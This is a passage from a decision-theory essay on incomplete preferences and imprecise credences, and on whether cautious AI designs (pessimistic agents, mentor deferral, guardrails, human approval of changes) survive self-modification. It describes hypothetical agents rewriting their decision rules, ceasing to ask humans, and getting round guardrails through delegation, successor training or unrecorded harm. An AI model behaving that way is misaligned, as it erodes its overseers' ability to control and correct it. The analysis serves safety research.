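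| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither uses his veto | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John never uses his veto, David gives his up one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David would reject the contract in the second row because it lowers the chance of anchovy too much. The contract in the third row leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts all the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both men gain.

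Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can gain by randomly adding preferences whenever it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. It can get the better of the first two more often without changing how often it gets the third. If an agent's preferences never have this pattern, they already fit a utility function, so only utility maximizers would have nothing to gain from committing to more preferences in this way.

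They present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and discuss several gaps in it. In their model, the traders consider only one exchange at a time, although they look far ahead when they sign the contract. This could describe an agent whose designer or training shapes its preferences in advance. It fits less well with an agent that notices its own losses and decides to change itself.

Thornley replied that the argument assumes a poor decision rule, under which an agent makes an exchange only if it strictly prefers what it would get. An agent that sees a series of exchanges coming can plan for them and keep its preferences incomplete. If it doesn't see them coming, it won't know that it has lost anything, so the loss gives it no motive to change.

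Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley responded that such an agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what might follow. In the pizza case, though, the pair must plan before they know which pizza they have. Once they know, the two men's preferences again conflict over each exchange. An agent that knows how likely various offers are, but decides about each only when it arrives, therefore falls between the two cases in Thornley's reply. It can foresee a loss and has a motive to bind itself.

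The gain also depends on the pattern of offers. In an example from Thornley, an agent must take X or Y and has no preference between them. It is equally likely that taking Y would lead to an improved X or that taking X would lead to an improved Y, and the agent learns which only after choosing. It has an even chance of missing an improvement whichever it takes, so committing itself always to take X gains it nothing.

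### Petersen's rule for keeping preferences incomplete

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns planning ahead into a general rule. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Richard Bradley 2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent first discards every option it ranks below another, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that the agent may not switch to a plan it earlier ranked below another available plan.

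Petersen proves that if an agent knows what decisions it may face and follows this rule, it never ends up with a plan that it ranks below another it could have followed. The result also covers uncertain events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version that uses backward induction removes this restriction. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

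The proofs assume precise credences, but the main step also works for maximality with a credal set, if every member gives each possible piece of evidence a positive probability. If no other plan is better than the agent's plan under every member, then after prior-by-prior updating, no other way of finishing the plan is better under every member. Otherwise, the agent could have improved the original plan under every member by including that way of finishing it. This can fail for Γ-maximin, for example in cases of dilation.

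Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. On this view, Petersen's rule makes all the completion happen at the start rather than preventing it. Petersen replied that a mule unable to compare hay with water may walk towards the hay without preferring it, and might go to the water if offered the same choice again. Petersen also proves that the rule never makes the agent complete all its preferences, even if it later discovers options it had never considered.

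Both are right about different things. An observer who sees the agent carry out only one plan can always find complete preferences that explain it, but those preferences may predict the wrong choice when the agent faces a new set of options. So whether the agent has converged on expected utility depends on whether we mean only its choices within a plan or all the choices it would make in other situations too.

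### Incomplete values and incomplete beliefs

Most of this debate concerns agents that can't compare outcomes, not agents with credal sets. Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* describes a woman who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche. She has no preference, and still has none when she remembers that the government offers free counselling to relatives of flood victims. More evidence would not help her, because she already knows what each choice will lead to. By contrast, an agent unsure whether to accept Bet A would know what to do if it knew whether rain was coming.

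The idea of a contract also applies to beliefs. We can treat the members of a credal set as a group that must agree unanimously to accept a bet. A member that gives rain a probability of 0.8 will veto A, and a member that gives it 0.1 will veto B. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the bookmaker offers, and both members give up their vetoes, each expects to gain 2.50 dollars from accepting whichever bet comes.

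Wentworth and Lorell mention in passing that their argument assumes John and David agree about how likely the various offers are. If they don't, there may be no contract that both find attractive. This qualification matters more here because the members of a credal set can easily differ on how likely the offers are. Evidence too thin to settle the probability of rain may also fail to settle what bookmakers will offer. As an earlier example showed, if the chance of being offered A could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, no single policy is better under every member than refusing both bets.

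Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with different beliefs could use bets or insurance to reach a deal. For example, David might accept less anchovy if the offers turned out as John predicted. The members of a credal set share the same money, so they can't gain by paying each other, but a deal could give more weight to whichever member predicts better. Suppose one member gives a coin a 0.9 chance of heads on each toss, another gives it 0.1, and they start with equal weight. If the first toss lands heads, the first member's weight rises to 90%. An agent that took the even mixture of the two as its prior and conditioned on the toss would shift its weights in the same way.

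The complete class theorem is also a stronger argument against incomplete beliefs than against incomplete preferences. Thornley objected to using it because it assumes complete preferences in any given circumstances. The woman who must choose between her parents doesn't meet this condition, but an agent that cares only about money does, however little it knows about the weather.

Bales and colleagues defend a principle that illustrates the difference. It permits an action if, in every state, the action's outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Suppose someone has no preference between a picnic and bowling, even if one of them comes with an extra 10 cents. A fair coin decides which of two envelopes contains a picnic voucher and which a bowling voucher, and the left envelope also contains 10 cents. The principle permits taking the right envelope, because its voucher is no worse than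 the contents of the left one however the coin lands. But any way of completing the person's preferences would favour the left envelope, because both have the same chance of each voucher and only the left one contains money.

The same principle permits John and David to refuse their contract. If they start with mushroom, the contract gives them anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, it gives them anchovy or pepperoni. In either case, they have no preference as a group for what the contract gives them over what they started with. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore resist Wentworth and Lorell's argument, even though both men expect to gain from the contract.

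An agent whose only incompleteness is in its beliefs can't make this defence. If it cares only about money, an action whose outcome is no worse in any state pays at least as much in every state, so its expected value is at least as high under every member of the credal set. The principle can therefore never justify an action that has lower expected value than an alternative under every member. If the bookmaker offers A and it doesn't rain, refusing leaves the agent 15 dollars worse off than accepting.

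### What a representing prior leaves open

In a 2024 exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, DiGiovanni and a commenter called Kaarel disputed whether the theorem would support maximizing expected utility with a single prior if it did rule out some of an imprecise agent's plans.

Kaarel argued that complete-class theorems support expected utility maximization and that nothing comparable supports maximality. DiGiovanni replied that such theorems show only that a good policy is consistent with maximizing expected utility under some prior. They don't determine which prior, and such a policy can also comply with maximality. An agent with a credal set could compare decision rules by other standards, follow the rule it finds most convincing, and still have a policy consistent with maximizing expected utility under some prior.

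Kaarel answered that maximality then gets credit only for the policies that agree with expected utility maximization. Kaarel conceded that no real agent can store and compute with a probability for every possible world, but thought the theorem still gave agents some reason to bring their thinking closer to that model, for example by estimating probabilities when diagnosing an illness.

They also disagreed about Γ-maximin. DiGiovanni pointed out that with a convex credal set and randomization, the policy it selects is best under some prior. Kaarel accepted this for a single choice of policy but not for the agent's preferences. The agent that wins a dollar for guessing the weather correctly, and has a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for rain, would rather let a coin toss decide its guess than guess "rain" and receive an extra cent. It would also prefer the toss to guessing "no rain" and receiving an extra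 cent. No single prior makes the toss better than both alternatives, so none supports both preferences. If a random device decided which pair of options to offer, an agent that chose afresh each time would show these preferences in its behaviour.

DiGiovanni is more convincing on what an agent must believe or compute. A prior of 0.5 and an instruction to accept whichever bet comes lead to the same choices about A and B, but the instruction requires no probability of rain. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other as a way of producing those choices. Kaarel is right that following maximality at each decision is not enough, since it permits an agent to refuse whichever bet comes.

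Kaarel also objected that if a credal set is wide enough to reflect real ignorance, maximality permits almost any action. DiGiovanni answered that we should not adjust our beliefs to get the amount of guidance we want. That seems right about beliefs, but it leaves such an agent with little to guide its actions.

### How far the pressure reaches

An agent's decision rule gives it a motive to abandon a strategy when an available alternative is better under every member of its credal set. If a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered bet A or bet B, it has a motive to abandon the strategy of refusing whichever bet is offered, but not the strategies of accepting only A, accepting only B, or accepting whichever is offered. The motive is no stronger than the gain from changing, and the agent has most reason to choose the remedy that takes the least effort, which may be a plan rather than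 a new prior.

An agent may still become precise without any such pressure. Thornley admits that an agent with no preference between two options has no reason to resist acquiring a preference, because whichever option it then chooses will be acceptable by its present standards. E-admissibility and maximality likewise permit an agent to adopt any prior in its credal set, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

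## Whether caution based on imprecision would survive self-improvement

Some AI designs rely on imprecision to make an agent cautious. The agent keeps a set of plausible views of the world and takes an action only if it looks acceptable under all of them. Otherwise, it leaves things as they are or asks a person. An agent that replaced the set with a single prior might lose this caution.

### One risky action

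Suppose an action gains 1 if a machine has no hidden fault and loses 20 if it has one. The agent's probability q of a fault ranges from 0.01 to 0.2. Acting is worth (1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q, which runs from 0.79 down to −3.2, and refusing is worth 0. Γ-maximin refuses, while E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice. If the agent adopts a single prior, its choice depends on which one:

| Prior adopted | Value of acting by that prior | Choice |
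|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | Act |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | Act |
| 0.105 (the midpoint) | −1.205 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | −3.2 | Refuse |

The two choices are equally good at a prior of 1/21 (about 0.048), so an agent that adopted any prior in the upper four fifths of its range would still refuse. Γ-maximin forbids adopting 0.03, which would lead the agent to act, because refusing guarantees 0. E-admissibility permits adopting 0.03, but it also permits the unmodified agent to act. An E-admissible agent that refuses is therefore cautious because of how it chooses among permitted options, and E-admissibility doesn't prevent it from changing how it chooses.

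Such an agent could also drift into precision. If it has a 1% chance of adopting a prior each time it reviews its own design, it has a 95% chance of having adopted one after 300 reviews. It would then have little reason to go back. With a prior of 0.03, it would expect to lose 0.37 each time it refused the action, as it used to.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent designed to be cautious. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes's rule. At each step, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined posterior probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

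Suppose the agent considering the risky action gives 70% of its posterior to a model on which q is 0.01, 20% to one on which it is 0.03 and 10% to one on which it is 0.2. If β is 0.95, the agent has to consider all three models, so it refuses. If β is 0.8, it considers only the first two and acts. An agent that averaged over the whole posterior would put the probability of a fault at 0.033 and also act.

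This agent's set of models comes from a precise posterior, so it can become an expected utility maximizer by using the weights it now ignores, without forming a new opinion. Levi's objection to changing one's mind without a reason therefore doesn't apply, and the worst-case rule is the only obstacle to the change.

Such an agent would seldom explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, for example a human, who can choose actions for it. The agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to 0.

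Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is not too hard to compute, consider a model that agrees with the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, no evidence can favour the true model over this one. If the disaster model has a prior weight of w, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

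1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in 10,000, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover all but a millionth of its posterior. The designers don't need to know what E is. But the result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and computing the agent's policy is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

One could treat "the agent rewrites its own decision rule" as such an event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never make the first rewrite unless the mentor chose it. This extends the theorem, since the formal agent always follows the same rule, and a rewrite would have to count as an event in its environment. Once the mentor had chosen one rewrite, the theorem would no longer cover rewrites in general, although it would still cover narrower events, such as the first rewrite that lowers β. This protection would also discourage useful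 rewrites as strongly as harmful ones.

Later work moved the pessimism into other parts of a system. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends a pessimistic imitator for a common training method, which penalizes an AI system for departing from a base policy that imitates people its developers trust. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of those people gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator takes the actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. It therefore rules out actions that those people might never take, as well as the actions they are known never to take, which an ordinary imitator would also rule out.

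*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. The guardrail has several theories of the world, one of which is right, but it isn't known which. Relying on the theory that predicts the most harm would be safe, but some theories are much less plausible than others. The guardrail therefore multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the highest product. In the fault example, the products are 0.007, 0.006 and 0.02, so it uses the theory that gives a fault a probability of 0.2. With a limit of 5%, it would block the action, although the average across the theories, 3.3%, is below the limit.

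Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory has some prior weight, then with enough independent observations the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. If evidence cut the weight of the most alarming theory from 10% to 2%, the guardrail would select the theory with a fault probability of 0.01 and allow the action. Evidence can therefore reduce this caution, but the agent being checked can't remove it by changing its own credences.

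### Where worst-case caution persists

A Γ-maximin agent that keeps to its best policy has no motive to change how it handles problems it has foreseen, so it will keep refusing the risky action. An infra-Bayesian agent that starts with its best policy also has no motive to change, but that policy may be less cautious. If one of its hypotheses allows any q from 0.01 to 0.03 and the other allows any q from 0.03 to 0.2, it refuses the risky action only if it gives the second a weight above about 10%.

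Cohen and Hutter's agent recalculates its policy at every step, using the models that are plausible at that point. It may therefore have the same motive to bind itself as the Γ-maximin agent with the ticket on the second coin toss. Binding itself to the plan that is best in the worst case would make it more consistent without making it reckless.

Caution is harder to preserve in problems the agent did not foresee. The midpoint prior refuses the original action, so Γ-maximin permits the agent to adopt that prior if it expects to face no other decision. Suppose a new action then becomes available that loses only 5 with probability q and otherwise gains 1. Its expected value is 1 − 6q, which is 0.37 at the midpoint but −0.2 at the top of the range. The rewritten agent would therefore take an action that the original agent would have refused.

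Adopting 0.2 would preserve both refusals, but it could make the agent reckless about other offers, since the least favorable prior depends on which offers are available. With a prior of 0.2, a contract that pays 21 if there is a fault has an expected value of 4.2. If the probability of a fault is really 0.01, the contract is worth only 0.21.

### Keeping to the status quo

A simpler design leaves things as they are unless some alternative is better under every member of the credal set, so the agent would refuse the risky action. The same rule also helps guard against drift when the agent considers rewriting itself. If the agent expects to face only the decision about that action, then under some members of the set, adopting a precise credence of 0.03 is worse than staying imprecise.

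However, its caution depends on what counts as the status quo. If the agent is already running the machine and has to decide each day whether to stop, stopping is worth 21q − 1 more than continuing. This difference ranges from −0.79 to 3.2, so the agent keeps the machine running.

The design can also make the agent forgo a sure gain when a hedge is available. Suppose that after refusing the action, the agent can buy a contract that costs 0.6 and pays 21 if the machine has a fault. The contract's expected value is 21q − 0.6, which ranges from −0.39 to 3.6, so an agent that considers it separately declines it too. The action and the contract together would have yielded 0.4 whether or not there was a fault. As with Elga's pair of bets, the agent has turned down a sure gain, which gives it a motive to change itself.

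The change could remove far more caution than the hedge requires. An agent takes both the action and the contract only if its prior is between about 0.029 and 0.048. An agent with any prior in that interval would also take the action when no contract is available. The gain of 0.4 is certain and harmless, but an agent that adopts a prior of 0.03 to get it will afterwards also take the action without the contract.

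Whether the rule requires this change depends on how often the contract accompanies the action. Let s be the share of occasions on which it does. Compared with refusing everything, adopting 0.03 is worth 0.4s + (1 − s)(1 − 21q). When q is 0.2, this is positive only if s is above 8/9. If s is lower, the agent stays as it is under the status-quo rule. If s is higher, adopting 0.03 is better under every member, even though the agent will still sometimes run the risk without insurance.

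A plan to act only when the contract is available would avoid this. The plan is worth 0.4s under every member, and an agent that has adopted it has no reason under the status-quo rule to switch to a prior of 0.03, which would do worse if q were 0.2. But the safety of the design depends on which rewrite the agent considers first. If it considers the prior first and adopts it, the plan will look like a loss of 0.37 on every occasion without a contract.

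### Asking a person

Instead of refusing, an agent could ask someone who knows whether the machine has a fault. If asking costs c, the agent pays c and then acts only if there is no fault, which is worth 1 − q − c. Asking is better than acting when c is below 20q, and better than refusing when c is below 1 − q. The choices at different costs are:

| Cost of asking | Γ-maximin | Prior of 0.01 | Prior of 0.03 | Prior of 0.105 |
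|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.5 | Ask | Act | Ask | Ask |
| 0.7 | Ask | Act | Act | Ask |
| 0.9 | Refuse | Act | Act | Refuse |

If asking lowers utility by less than 0.2, it is the best option under every prior in the credal set, so the agent would keep asking whichever of those priors it adopted. If asking lowers utility by 0.5, it is still better than refusing under every prior in the set, but acting without asking is better than asking when q is below 0.025, so E-admissibility permits the agent to stop asking.

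An agent might also be designed to ask whenever its decision rule permits more than one option. After it adopted a precise prior, that would hardly ever happen, so the agent would stop asking even when an answer would be valuable and easy to get. An agent that asks because the answer is worth the effort of getting it doesn't depend on imprecision in this way.

This depends on the person being good at spotting faults. Suppose the person never raises a false alarm but misses half of all faults. Asking, and acting if the person finds nothing, is then worth 1 − 11q before subtracting any loss from asking itself. That is −1.2 at the top of the range, so the Γ-maximin agent refuses without asking. The person must catch at least 80% of faults for this policy to be worth at least 0 there. A precise agent with a prior of 0.03 would still accept a loss of up to 0.3 to ask, but it would accept less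 as the person's advice became less informative compared with its own knowledge. If self-improvement makes the advice relatively less informative, the agent may stop asking even though its rule hasn't changed.

Some agents are designed so that their requests for help become rare. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has met before. The agent decides when to ask by measuring the distance between situations, so it doesn't need a credal set. The paper motivates the design with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. No agent can learn which is which by experiment without risking permanent harm.

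Plaut and colleagues prove that if knowledge carries over between similar situations, both the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate of asking can fall to 0. This may be slow, because when situations are described by n numbers, their bound on total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall after a million steps is about 0.03 when n is 1 and about 0.5 when n is 10. The agent stops asking because it has learned from the mentor, which is a better reason than having adopted a convenient prior. But the proof assumes a fixed algorithm, so it does not show that an agent able to rewrite the algorithm would keep it.

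### Putting the caution somewhere else

Designers could put the caution into the agent's utilities. If a fault counted as a loss of 100 instead of 20, acting would be worth 1 − 101q, which is negative at every fault probability q from 0.01 to 0.2. The agent would then refuse to act, whichever prior in the set it adopted. An agent that maximizes expected utility would also judge its own way of choosing to be best, so it would have no motive to abandon this caution later. But designers can do this only for harms they can describe, and Cohen and Hutter turned to pessimism because nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment.

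Building in aversion to risk is less stable. Pettigrew and colleagues show this with an example based on the work of the economist Maurice Allais. An agent thinks there is an 11% chance that it will face a choice between a sure £1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of £5 million. If it will otherwise receive £1 million, then under many theories of risk aversion it would instruct a proxy to take the sure money, which guarantees £1 million. If it will otherwise receive nothing, then under the same theories it would instruct the proxy to gamble, because a 10% chance of £5 million looks better than an 11% chance of £1 million. So whichever option the agent would choose when facing the decision itself, in one of these two situations it would want a proxy, such as a successor system, to choose differently.

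Designers could have an agent with a permissive rule choose the permitted option with the highest minimum value, as Levi allows. The agent would still refuse the risky action, but it must apply this test to whole plans or it will again miss the hedge. Designers could instead have the agent always pick by one cautious prior in its credal set. It would then have no motive to change, but they would have to find a prior that is cautious about every kind of decision.

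Designers could also require a person's approval for changes to the credal set, the decision rule or how the agent picks. It is hard to decide which other changes should need approval, because an agent could leave all three untouched and still lose its caution by delegating the risky action to another system, training a successor on selected data or changing which models count as plausible. A broader requirement would catch more of these changes but take more of people's time, and people who receive many requests may check each one less carefully.

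A separate guardrail avoids relying on the agent's own wish to remain cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor, to block an agent's actions when the predicted risk is too high. The paper leaves open whether this would be enough if the agent hid its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would also need constraints on the agent's design. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an agent might steer towards unusual situations in which the system records no harm although harm has occurred.

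Simpler forms of screening are already in use. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026) that Anthropic screens every action by the AI agents on its main internal research platform before the action takes effect. In August, Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 actions.

For now, developers decide how AI systems change, with growing help from the systems themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Developers needn't apply the decision rule of the system they are changing. If faults turned out to be as rare as one in a hundred, a system that refused the risky action would forgo an expected 0.79 each time, and its developers could reasonably make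 it bolder. They could also make it bolder too early, by lowering β to make a product more useful. The system's own unwillingness to make this change would not prevent it, even if another model proposed the change. A model with a prior of 0.03 would calculate that the system's caution forgoes an expected 0.37 per occasion, whatever the system's own rule recommended.
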